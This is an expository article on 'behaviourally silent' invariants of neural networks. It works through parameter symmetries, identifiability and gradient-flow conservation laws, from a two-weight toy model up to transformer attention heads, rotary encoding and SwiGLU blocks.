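# Behaviourally silent invariants of neural networks

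## Weights, outputs and behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of them. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, and people use the network on inputs that mostly were not among the examples.

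An invariant is a quantity or property that stays the same while other things change. Physicists use invariants to predict things they have not yet observed. In beta decay, a form of radioactivity, some energy seemed to go missing. Wolfgang Pauli assumed that energy was still conserved, and in 1930 he proposed that an unseen neutral particle carried away the missing energy. According to CERN's *Neutrinos detected at last!*, Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan sent Pauli a telegram on 14 June 1956 to report that they had detected the particle.

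Neural networks have exact invariants too. Some changes to the weights leave every output the same, and some combinations of weights stay constant throughout an idealized form of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count these conservation laws among the signs that a "mechanics" of learning, modelled on physics, is emerging. An invariant that predicted outputs would be valuable, because testing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. But nobody can use the known invariants to predict what a model will do on an untested input.

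The quantities conserved during training depend on the weights, and very different weights can produce identical outputs. This is much of the reason these invariants can be behaviourally silent. The conservation law Pauli relied on, by contrast, concerned the energy of decay products, which experimenters measure. A precise explanation has to distinguish the weights, the function they compute, and the behaviour of the system in use.

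### The three levels

A network's weights, written together as θ, are a list of numbers that determine a function, f_θ, from inputs to outputs. Two networks compute the same function only if they agree on every possible input, including those that nobody will ever type in. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call the map from weights to functions the realization map, and point out that in many architectures it sends many weight settings to the same function, so the function only partly determines the weights.

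A model's behaviour consists of its outputs over all the inputs it may receive in use, and the effects of those outputs when they feed back into later inputs. In a language model, several steps lie between function and behaviour. The function takes the text so far and returns a score for every token that could come next. Separate software, the decoder, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

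Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a customer-support agent that has four possible next steps. The network gives a score of 2.5 to looking up the order, 1.35 to escalating the case, 1.0 to asking for clarification and −1.0 to denying the request. The decoder converts these scores into probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the higher-scoring steps. At the standard temperature they are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. At half that temperature the chance of a denial falls below 0.1 per cent, and at double it rises to about 8 per cent. Customers would notice the difference even though the weights and the function have not changed.

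An agent, meaning a model that can act through software tools, adds a further loop. A program reads an action out of the generated text and carries it out, and the result becomes part of the next input. Hydari and Iqbal write the cycle as

S_r → Y_r → A_r → O_r → S_{r+1},

where S_r is the state of the agent at round r (the goal, the conversation, stored material, available tools and surroundings), Y_r the generated text, A_r the action and O_r the observation that comes back. One different token in Y_r can lead to a different database query, and from then on the agent works with inputs that it would otherwise never have received. Behaviour thus depends on the function together with the decoder, the tools and the outside world.

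Even the exact function is an idealization of the running machine, because computers round numbers and the order of an addition can then affect the result. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models on 12 configurations that differed in the type of processor, the number of processors and the number of requests handled together. The decoder always took the most probable token, which ruled out random sampling. For one 7-billion-parameter model in a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. With 32-bit arithmetic that variation disappeared. Rounding can therefore change a model's behaviour, though more precise arithmetic removes most of the effect. The theory of invariants does not include rounding.

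### A model with two weights

The smallest model that shows the gap between weights and function is

f(x) = abx.

Consider a network with one input x and two weights, a and b, which multiplies the input by b and then multiplies the result by a. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a toy example, and *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) uses the same model with other letters. The network is little use as a predictor, because it can only represent a straight line through the origin with slope ab. But it has two weights to set that slope, one more than it needs. The settings (a, b) = (2, 2), (4, 1) and (1, 4) all compute 4x, as does every other pair whose product is 4, such as (8, ½) or (−2, −2), so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

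Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a number that says how badly the outputs fit the examples, and it is usually an average over all of them:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where x_i is an example input, y_i the desired output, and ℓ the penalty for the difference between the output and y_i. Suppose there is one example, x = 1 with desired output 4, and the penalty is half the squared error. The loss of the small model is then ½(ab − 4)².

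Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and each step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t).

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. For the small model, the gradient is ((ab − 4)b, (ab − 4)a). Training starts at (1, 2), where the slope is 2 and the gradient is (−4, −2). With η = 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (1.4, 2.2), where the slope is 3.08. The second step raises the slope to about 3.73, and the weights eventually settle near (1.68, 2.38), where the slope is 4.

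Gradient flow is the limiting case in which the steps become infinitely small and the weights glide down the slope of the loss:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

From the same starting weights, gradient flow settles near (1.66, 2.40) and learns the same function as gradient descent with slightly different weights. Theorists prefer gradient flow because exact conservation laws hold for it. Marcotte and colleagues note that these laws hold only approximately when training uses finite steps and, as is usual, computes each step from a random subset of the data.

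### Three meanings of "invariant"

The word "invariant" covers three different claims about a network, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

"Invariant" can mean that something stays the same when the weights change. For example, if a network's output depends on two weights, a and b, only through their product ab, then multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves ab and every output unchanged. This kind of change to the weights is called a parameter symmetry.

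An invariant can also be a quantity that stays the same during training. In the small model, this holds for a² − b², a simple case of what the literature calls balance. In the gradient-flow run above, it starts at 1 − 4 = −3 and is still −3 at the end. The standard definition requires a conserved quantity to stay fixed from every starting point and on every dataset, so that it reflects the design of the network and the training method rather than the examples.

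Finally, it can mean that something is true of every model of a given design. For any a and b, f(0) = 0 and doubling the input doubles the output, so training cannot turn this model into x + 1.

| Quantity in f(x) = abx | Same for all weights that compute the same function? | Fixed during gradient flow on every dataset? | Same for all choices of a and b? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | yes | no | no |
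| a² − b² | no | yes | no |
| f(0) | yes | yes | yes |

The first two rows are close to opposites. Training has to change ab, or the model would learn nothing. The value of a² − b² is 0 at (a, b) = (2, 2), 15 at (4, 1) and −15 at (1, 4), although all three settings compute 4x.

Noether's theorem of 1918 derives a conservation law from every continuous symmetry of a broad class of physical systems. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that the analogy holds only in part for training, because a network can have more independent symmetries than conserved quantities.

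Conserved quantities of training also differ from energy in when they apply. Energy is conserved during the motion that a physicist wants to predict, whereas a quantity such as a² − b² is conserved while the weights change during training, and users generally run the model after training has ended. Every weight is constant by then, so knowing that a² − b² is constant adds nothing. Its value could still matter if it restricts the outputs.

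### Behaviourally silent quantities

That last question needs a definition. Take a network design. Let Θ be the set of all its possible weight settings and F the set of all functions that those settings compute. Let Q be a quantity that has a value Q(θ) at each setting θ. Then Q is behaviourally silent if, for every value c that Q can take and every function f in F, some setting θ satisfies both

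Q(θ) = c and f_θ = f.

Every value of Q is compatible with every function the network could compute, so learning the value of Q doesn't rule out any function. The definition allows degenerate exceptions, which are special functions or values that make up a vanishing share of the possibilities.

The definition refers to functions, but it also applies to behaviour. When the decoder, tools and environment are fixed, a finished model's weights affect its behaviour only through the function they compute. A quantity that does not rule out any function therefore does not rule out any behaviour that the design allows.

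The order in which neurons are numbered is an easy test. A neuron is a unit that forms a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple rule and passes the result on. Consider a network with two of them,

f(x) = a₁ max(0, b₁x) + a₂ max(0, b₂x),

and let Q record which neuron, number 1 or number 2, has the larger incoming weight b. Suppose neuron 1 has b₁ = 1 and a₁ = 3, and neuron 2 has b₂ = −2 and a₂ = 5. The network returns 3 for the input 1 and 10 for the input −1. Now swap the two neurons together with their weights. Q changes from 1 to 2, but the sum has the same two terms and every output is as before. Should the incoming weights be equal, one neuron can take over the whole outgoing weight, which leaves the other idle and free to have any incoming weight at all. Both values of Q are thus available for every function, and Q is silent without exception.

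This holds for the mathematical function. On a real processor, a new numbering may change the order of addition, which can change the result. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the 16-bit sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 depends on the order.

A network's output for one fixed input is not behaviourally silent, because its value excludes some functions. In the model abx, the output for x = 1 is the product ab, and if that output is 4, the model must compute the function 4x. In a larger network, the output for one input excludes less, but it still excludes every function that gives a different output for that input.

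The definition concerns what is possible, not what is likely, so a silent quantity may still correlate with certain functions among the networks that training produces. The definition also compares only settings within one design. Every function in F satisfies f(0) = 0, so this property excludes nothing within F, but it does keep functions such as x + 1 out of F. A property of the whole design therefore has to be judged against the functions that other designs could compute.

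A quantity that is not silent is not necessarily informative enough. The answers to all the training examples together rule out an enormous number of functions, but Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training set, compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and generalise differently to inputs outside it.

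## Weight changes that leave the outputs unchanged

The model abx has one kind of parameter symmetry: multiplying a by a nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Larger networks have many more kinds. Robert Hecht-Nielsen posed the problem of describing them in 1990, and mathematicians have worked on it ever since. A complete list for a given architecture would determine how much the weights can vary without changing the function they compute.

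### Symmetries and orbits

Formally, a parameter symmetry is a reversible change T of the weights that satisfies

f_{T(θ)}(x) = f_θ(x) for every input x and every setting θ.

Applying two symmetries in succession gives another symmetry, and each symmetry has an inverse that restores the old weights, so the symmetries form a group. The orbit of a setting is the set of all settings that the group can reach from it. In the model abx, the orbit of (2, 2) under rescaling is the curve ab = 4. Some symmetries are discrete, such as swapping two neurons, while others are continuous and let the weights move gradually along the orbit. The orbit's dimension is the number of independent directions in which the weights can move this way.

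A weight change that leaves the function unchanged always preserves the loss, but a change that preserves the loss can still alter the function. Consider the model wx + v and a dataset with the single input x = 1. Raising w by 1 and lowering v by 1 preserves the output at x = 1, and so the loss, but lowers the output at x = 0 by 1. Some changes preserve the loss on every possible dataset and still alter the function. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a training method without labels, in which the loss depends only on the inner products between pairs of outputs. Applying the same rotation to all the outputs preserves every inner product but changes nearly every output.

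### Reordering, flipping and rescaling neurons

A network with one hidden layer of h neurons computes

f(x) = Σ a_i σ(b_i·x + c_i),

where b_i holds the incoming weights of neuron i, c_i is an added constant (the bias), a_i is the outgoing weight, and σ is the activation, the simple rule that each neuron applies. As in the earlier example with two neurons, they can trade places, here in h! ways.

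Further symmetries depend on σ. The S-shaped function tanh, a common choice in older networks, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Hence

a tanh(b·x + c) = (−a) tanh(−b·x − c),

and flipping the signs of all the weights at one neuron has no effect on the output. With ten neurons, reordering and sign flips together give 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, settings for a typical function. These settings are isolated points.

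Most theoretical work now concerns the ReLU activation, max(0, z). For every positive k, max(0, kz) = k max(0, z), so multiplying b and c by k and dividing a by k leaves the output unchanged. Each ReLU neuron therefore adds one direction in which the weights can vary continuously without changing the output. ReLU has no sign symmetry, because a neuron with flipped signs would respond to the opposite half of the inputs.

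Zhao and colleagues describe the general pattern behind these cases. If a change to an activation's input changes its output in a known, reversible way, the next layer can undo that change. Where two layers have no activation between them, as happens in two places in attention, any invertible matrix can be inserted between them as long as its inverse follows.

### Attention heads

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine information from different tokens in units called attention heads. Each token enters as a row of d numbers, x. The head multiplies it by a matrix W_Q to form a query and by a matrix W_K to form a key, both of length d_h. The score between tokens m and n is the inner product of a query and a key:

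s_mn = (x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)ᵀ = x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ.

The head converts the scores into positive proportions that sum to 1 and uses them to average the tokens' values, xW_V. A fourth matrix, W_O, carries the average back to length d. Only the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_Oᵀ enter the result, so for any invertible matrices A and B the changes

W_Q → W_Q A, W_K → W_K (A⁻¹)ᵀ
W_V → W_V B, W_O → W_O (B⁻¹)ᵀ

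cancel out. Heads, like neurons, can also trade places.

For an idealized head of dimension 128, with its own four matrices and no normalization between them, A has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. Small independent changes to these entries keep A invertible, so the query-key orbit has 16,384 dimensions, provided that W_Q and W_K have full rank. If d is 4,096, the two matrices hold 1,048,576 numbers, and the symmetry makes 1.6 per cent of them redundant. *Your Query Is My Key* (Sidharth SS, 2026) examines the effect of halving this count by setting W_Q equal to W_K. The score of token m for token n then always equals the score of n for m, and no token can give itself a negative score. Setting the matrices equal therefore changes which functions the head can compute, whereas the symmetry changes only the weights that represent a given function.

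### What rotary encoding removes

Attention in this form has no information about the order of the tokens. Early transformers added a position signal to each token before it reached the head. As Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, point out, the original version of that signal merely shifts the input and leaves the head's symmetries alone. Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, works inside the head. It divides the d_h coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes

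s_mn = x_m W_Q R_{m−n} W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ,

where R_{m−n} is the rotation that belongs to the distance between the tokens. The matrix A now cancels only if A R_{m−n} A⁻¹ = R_{m−n} at every distance.

Most matrices fail this condition even for a single pair of coordinates. Suppose the query and key are both (1, 1), which gives a score of 2. Doubling the query's first coordinate and halving the key's gives (2, 1) and (½, 1), and the score is still 2. But if the tokens are a quarter turn apart, the original key becomes (−1, 1), for a score of 0, while the rescaled key becomes (−1, ½), for a score of −1.5. Doubling the whole query and halving the whole key would preserve the score at any turn, as would rotating both through the same angle, because these changes give the same result whether they are made before or after the turn.

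Scaling and rotation are the only changes within a pair that leave the outputs unchanged. Different pairs can't mix because they rotate at different speeds. A head of dimension 128 has 64 pairs with two free numbers each, so rotary encoding reduces the query-key directions from 16,384 to 128. All 16,384 value-output directions remain, because rotary encoding does not act there.

With fewer redundant directions, the same number of weights covers a larger family of functions. Tran and colleagues offer this as a reason for the popularity of rotary encoding, though a larger family need not contain better functions. Other published counts are lower because they include only rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses symmetries to find weights that still work well when stored in fewer bits. It counts one angle per pair, or 64 for this head, and leaves this freedom unused because it is so small. It also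 notes that when several query heads share one key and one value matrix, all the heads in the group must share the same change between value and output.

Using the correct symmetry group has practical consequences. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) describes a training method that corrects for a network's symmetries. On a small benchmark with rotary attention, a version for arbitrary rotations reached a final accuracy of 0.955, while a version for only the rotations that rotary encoding permits reached 0.977, with half the variance between runs. This result is consistent with the algebra, but one small task is weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

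### When the function determines the weights

All the settings in one orbit compute the same function, but settings outside the orbit may compute it too. A design is identifiable up to a group of symmetries if any two settings that compute the same function lie in the same orbit.

The model abx meets this standard except where ab = 0. Rescaling connects all the settings with a given nonzero slope, but (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all compute the zero function and no rescaling leads from one to another. Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, therefore call a symmetry group maximal if it connects all settings that compute the same function, outside a negligible set such as the settings with ab = 0. They also observe that a complete group always exists in principle, because one can define a group that shuffles the settings that compute each function. The hard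 part is finding one whose changes people can write down using operations such as permutation, scaling or matrix multiplication.

If two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function and neither has redundant neurons, they can differ only in the order of their neurons and the signs of their weights. Subtracting one network from the other gives a weighted sum of tanh terms that is zero everywhere. Apart from sign flips and constant terms, tanh terms with different incoming weights are linearly independent, so the sum can be zero everywhere only if all its coefficients are zero. Every neuron must therefore have a partner in the other network that cancels it. Redundant neurons have to be excluded because, for example, a neuron with outgoing weight zero can have any incoming weights. Héctor Sussmann worked out the conditions in 1992. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) recount in *Most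 ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that his work traced the failures of identifiability to networks larger than their function requires.

Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the result to tanh networks of any depth. "Aside from technicalities", a network's exact output for every possible input determines its weights and architecture, including the number of layers. Fefferman (1994), *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, gives the proof. Because the theorem requires the output for every input, it does not let anyone infer the rest of the function from a finite set of tests. It also does not automatically extend to other activations. For a class of polynomial activations, *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves identifiability up to reordering with one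 hidden layer, but the general result for deeper networks depends on an open conjecture.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

ReLU networks can allow more kinds of weight change that leave the outputs unchanged, because a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero on part of its input. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives only zero or positive values from the first. If its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it never switches on, and small changes to those weights have no effect on any output. Reordering or rescaling neurons cannot produce these changes. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call such extra freedom a hidden symmetry.

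They describe three other ways a hidden symmetry can arise. Two neurons in neighbouring layers may never be active on the same input, so the weight between them can vary without changing the output. A later layer may erase a detail that earlier layers produced, along with the effect of the weights responsible. Or the signals that reach a layer may all lie in a flat subspace, so the boundary between a neuron's "on" and "off" regions can tilt outside that subspace without changing the output. Unlike rescaling, which is possible at every weight setting, hidden symmetries exist only at some.

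To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several network designs. For each setting they estimated the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function. Continuous hidden symmetries lower this number. In networks of depth 4 with 5, 10 or 15 inputs and hidden layers of the same width, 25, 48 and 66 per cent of the settings, respectively, reached the maximum. At depth 6 the shares were 1, 3 and 5 per cent. These networks were tiny and untrained, so the percentages do not transfer to large trained models, but hidden symmetries are clearly not rare.

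Grillo and Montúfar prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two units in its input layer and in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings with no hidden symmetries. Rescaling each hidden neuron still removes one dimension, so the largest possible functional dimension is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 weights and biases, and its function can vary in at most 10 independent ways. Grillo and Montúfar also construct a region where hidden symmetries remain even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. Sussmann's explanation, which attributes hidden symmetries to spare neurons, is therefore incomplete for ReLU networks.

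*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes all the weight settings that produce a typical function in one family of three-layer networks. It also gives an efficient algorithm that decides from the weights alone whether two networks in this family compute the same function. The paper constructs networks in which every pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking a deep network piece by piece can miss redundancy that arises only when the layers are combined.

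### How complete the list is for transformers

For a single layer of attention heads, the list of weight changes that leave the outputs unchanged is complete. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem for heads without rotary encoding. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and inserting invertible matrices turns one layer into the other. The theorem requires matrices of full rank and heads with different query-key products, conditions that randomly chosen weights meet with probability 1. The paper also proves the counterpart for rotary encoding, with the scale-and-rotate blocks in place of arbitrary query-key matrices. The central step resembles the one for tanh. Distinct heads are linearly independent, so if two layers compute the same function, their heads must cancel in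 pairs when one layer's output is subtracted from the other's.

In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) reached the same groups and tested them on trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. Weight changes from these groups preserved the outputs to machine precision, while changes from outside them caused large errors. They counted more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million weights, or about 1 per cent of the number of weights. This count matches a model with 12 layers of 12 heads of dimension 64, which gives 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648.

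The papers disagree about whole models, which are harder to characterize. Wang and Wang give the group of a full transformer as the product of the groups of its layers. Tran and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has a complete characterization across the layers of deep models. They cite a symmetry that a product of separate attention groups cannot include. In networks with a certain type of normalization, rotating the vectors that pass between layers leaves the outputs unchanged if every layer's weights rotate to match. This rotation changes W_Q W_Kᵀ in every head, which no output-preserving change inside a single head can do, so the product of the layer groups is better read as a minimum for the full model's group.

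### Searching for symmetries by training

Researchers have derived most known symmetries by hand, one architecture at a time. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) automates the search with an auxiliary neural network that proposes changes to the weights of the network under study. Training penalizes the auxiliary network when its changes affect the loss or when successive changes fail to combine as the elements of a mathematical group must. To keep the problem small, the method can search one part of a network and extend the result to the whole. This is valid when the rest of the network depends on that part's weights only through that part's output. The method found symmetries, some of them new, in several architectures, including pretrained transformers.

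Many of these changes are data-dependent, meaning they preserve the outputs on one particular batch of inputs but not necessarily on others. The paper also gives an explicit method for constructing such changes in a hidden layer with more neurons than the batch has inputs. The method sets aside as many neurons as there are inputs, lets the other neurons change freely, and then adjusts the outgoing weights of the neurons set aside to restore the old outputs. This adjustment only requires solving a linear system, which has exactly one solution if the activations of the neurons set aside are linearly independent across the batch.

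A weight change can preserve a network's outputs on a finite batch but alter them on other inputs. For example, suppose a two-neuron network computes f(x) = tanh(x) + tanh(x), and the batch contains only x = 1, where the output is 1.52. Doubling the second neuron's incoming weight and reducing the first neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 0.734 keeps the output at x = 1 the same, but lowers the output at x = 3 from 1.99 to 1.73. A search that tests invariance on a finite batch can therefore return changes that a user would eventually notice. Establishing that a change is a symmetry of the function requires a proof for all inputs. According to Zhao and colleagues, it is still an open question whether the known symmetries are complete across architectures.

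### A catalogue of ways to write one function

With a complete list of these weight changes for an entire language model, an engineer could take one set of weights and generate all the others that compute the same function. A suitable algorithm might also establish that two sets of weights agree on every input without running either, as Gegenfurtner and colleagues can for their three-layer networks. No amount of testing can establish this. But the algorithm would show only whether two models compute the same function, so two copies of a dangerous model would pass.

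Reorderings, rescalings and matrix insertions come from the network's design, so they are the same for every function that design can compute. For example, changing (a, b) to (ka, b/k) preserves a slope of −400 just as it preserves a slope of 4. Hidden symmetries do vary with the weights, and Grigsby and colleagues associate low functional dimension with simpler functions that are more likely to generalize well. However, they left the effect of training for future work, and Zhao and colleagues report in their survey that two weight settings can compute the same function but have different functional dimensions. Functional dimension therefore depends partly on how the weights represent the function.

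The quantities that no symmetry can alter, such as ab in the small model, identify the function. For a head without rotary encoding, *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) proposes working directly with the query-key and value-output products. This expresses the same function without the redundancy, but one still has to compute its output on an untested input.

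## Quantities that stay fixed during training

Under gradient flow, the weights never move in a direction that leaves the function unchanged. Such a move would also leave the loss unchanged, so the loss has no slope in that direction. For example, the gradient never points in the direction that rescales a ReLU neuron. Most known conserved quantities follow from this.

### The balance in the two-weight model

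In the model f(x) = abx, the loss depends on the weights only through the slope s = ab. Let g be the rate at which the loss rises with s. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂a = gb and ∂L/∂b = ga.

Gradient flow moves each weight against its own derivative:

da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga.

The squares of the two weights therefore change at the same rate:

d(a²)/dt = 2a · da/dt = −2gab
d(b²)/dt = 2b · db/dt = −2gab

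Subtracting the second line from the first gives d(a² − b²)/dt = 0.

The dataset and the loss enter only through g, which cancels, so the balance stays fixed whatever the network learns. The weights therefore move along a hyperbola. The earlier run from (1, 2) follows a² − b² = −3 and stops where that curve meets ab = 4.

A hyperbola has two separate branches, and a continuous path cannot jump from one to the other. A conserved quantity can therefore take different values on two branches with the same balance, as Tran and colleagues point out in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*. In a run that starts at (4, 1), for instance, a stays positive, but the slope can still turn negative because b can change sign.

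### Neurons, layers and attention heads

The same argument works for a ReLU neuron with outgoing weights a_i, incoming weights b_i and bias c_i. Multiplying b_i and c_i by a number slightly above 1, and dividing a_i by the same number, leaves the loss unchanged. The derivatives must therefore satisfy

a_i·∂L/∂a_i = b_i·∂L/∂b_i + c_i ∂L/∂c_i.

Under gradient flow, this means ‖a_i‖² and ‖b_i‖² + c_i² change at the same rate, so their difference stays fixed. Every hidden neuron has its own balance. The two neurons in the earlier example have outgoing weights 3 and 5 and incoming weights 1 and −2, so their balances are 9 − 1 = 8 and 25 − 4 = 21. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image, each hidden channel has one balance.

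Linear networks, which have no activation, obey a stronger law. Take f(x) = W₂W₁x, and let G be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. Gradient flow gives

dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ and dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG.

Both W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ then change at the rate −(W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂), so the whole matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays fixed. Its diagonal entries are the balances of the individual neurons. Each off-diagonal entry involves two neurons and has no counterpart in ReLU networks. In deeper linear networks, the corresponding matrix stays fixed for each pair of neighbouring layers.

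*Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024) credits these balances to earlier work, including Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) on linear networks and Du, Hu and Lee (2018) on ReLU networks.

An attention head contains two such products of matrices, W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_Oᵀ. Without rotary encoding, it therefore conserves

W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K and W_VᵀW_V − W_OᵀW_O.

Rotary encoding removes most of the query-key symmetries and therefore most of the query-key conservation laws. For each pair of coordinates, the only quantity that stays fixed is the squared norm of the pair's query weights minus that of its key weights. Rotary encoding does not affect the value-output conservation law.

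### A test that covers every dataset

Marcotte and colleagues put these cases under one criterion in 2023. Let h be any smooth function of the weights. Under gradient flow it changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h·dθ/dt = −∇h·∇L.

This rate is zero for every dataset exactly when ∇h is perpendicular to every possible loss gradient at that weight setting. For h to stay fixed throughout training, this must hold at all settings. In the two-weight model, every loss gradient is a multiple of (b, a), and the balance has gradient (2a, −2b). The inner product of these two vectors is 2ab − 2ab = 0, so the balance meets the condition.

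The criterion also turns the search for laws into an equation. For the two-weight model, h must satisfy

b · ∂h/∂a + a · ∂h/∂b = 0,

and the solutions are the functions that stay constant along each branch of the hyperbolas. A particular dataset may produce fewer gradient directions and so allow further conserved quantities.

### How many independent laws there are

If a² − b² stays fixed, so does its square, but the square adds no information. Marcotte and colleagues therefore count laws as independent only if their gradients are linearly independent. These gradients must all be perpendicular to the loss gradients, so the number of independent laws is at most the number of weights minus the number of independent directions among the loss gradients.

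The number of independent conservation laws can be lower than the number of weights minus the number of dimensions the loss gradients span. For example, a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs has eight weights and computes a 2 × 2 matrix, so at typical weights the loss gradients span four dimensions. This allows up to four laws, but the conserved matrix is symmetric, so it supplies only three.

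There is no fourth conservation law because a conserved quantity must also stay fixed when the network trains on several datasets in turn. Such training can move the weights in a direction that no single gradient points in, much as a driver can shift a car sideways by moving forwards and backwards with different steering.

Mathematicians find the extra directions with the Lie bracket. For two vector fields u and v, which assign a direction of movement to every weight setting, it is

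[u, v] = (∂u)v − (∂v)u,

where ∂u and ∂v are the matrices of their derivatives. One adds brackets until no new directions appear. If the resulting number of directions, k, is the same at all nearby settings, a network with D weights has exactly D − k independent laws near that setting. In the linear example, k is 5 and the number of laws is 8 − 5 = 3. For a two-layer ReLU network the brackets add nothing, and the count is one law per hidden neuron.

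A network can have more symmetries than conservation laws because rotations yield no law. In an attention head of dimension 128 without rotary encoding, the query and key weights can change in 16,384 independent directions without affecting the head's outputs. The conserved query-key matrix has 128 × 129/2 = 8,256 independent entries, which give 8,256 laws. The other 8,128 directions correspond to rotations. With rotary encoding, only 128 directions leave the outputs unchanged, one scaling and one rotation for each of the 64 pairs of dimensions. Only the scalings yield laws, so there are 64 laws.

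### Complete lists for current architectures

In 2023, Marcotte and colleagues proved that the known conservation laws are the only ones for two-layer linear and ReLU networks, and their computations on small examples suggested the same for deeper networks. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) proved this for deep ReLU networks with at least two neurons in every layer, in *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. Such a network has exactly as many independent conservation laws as hidden neurons.

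This proof describes the network by the products of the weights along each path from input to output. The 2023 paper had left open whether, for deep networks, datasets can produce every gradient direction this description allows. If they cannot, further laws could exist.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, studied networks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. In a very narrow network, with two ReLU blocks and a single number passing between them, they found a region of weight settings with three conservation laws, although the blocks taken separately have only two. They found no extra law in numerical tests of wider networks with two blocks. They also proved that a skip connection does not change the laws of the block it bypasses. In a deep network without normalization layers, the laws that involve only one block's weights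 are exactly the laws of that block in isolation.

The same paper gave a complete list for one attention head but not for several. Tran and colleagues proved in 2026 that several heads together have no laws beyond those of the individual heads. They also covered rotary encoding and the other common parts of a transformer:

| Block | What stays fixed under gradient flow | Independent laws |
|---|---|---|
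| Attention head of dimension d_h, no rotary encoding | W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K and W_VᵀW_V − W_OᵀW_O | d_h(d_h + 1) |
| Attention head of dimension d_h, rotary encoding | one query-key balance per pair of coordinates, and W_VᵀW_V − W_OᵀW_O | d_h/2 + d_h(d_h + 1)/2 |
| GELU or SiLU block | nothing | 0 |
| SwiGLU block with h hidden units | one balance per hidden unit | h |
| Softmax gate for a mixture of experts, input width d | the sum of the experts' gate vectors | d |

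The balance disappears for GELU and SiLU, which are smooth alternatives to ReLU. A single SiLU neuron, f(x) = a · SiLU(bx) with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), shows why. At a = b = 1, the output's gradient with respect to (a, b) is about (0.73, 0.93) for the input 1 and (−0.27, −0.07) for the input −1. These vectors span the plane of weights, so no nonzero ∇h can be perpendicular to both. For a ReLU neuron, the two gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so such a ∇h exists.

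The SwiGLU block, now widespread in large language models, computes

f(x) = A(SiLU(Bx) ⊙ Cx),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The factor Cx passes through no activation, so multiplying one row of C by k and dividing the matching column of A by k changes nothing. For each hidden unit, the squared size of its column in A minus that of its row in C stays fixed. The matrix B appears in no law.

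These laws constrain training very little. In a block with an input and output width of 4,096 and 14,336 hidden units, the three matrices hold 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 = 176,160,768 weights. The block has 14,336 laws, or one for every 12,288 weights, so the weights can still move in more than 176 million independent directions during training.

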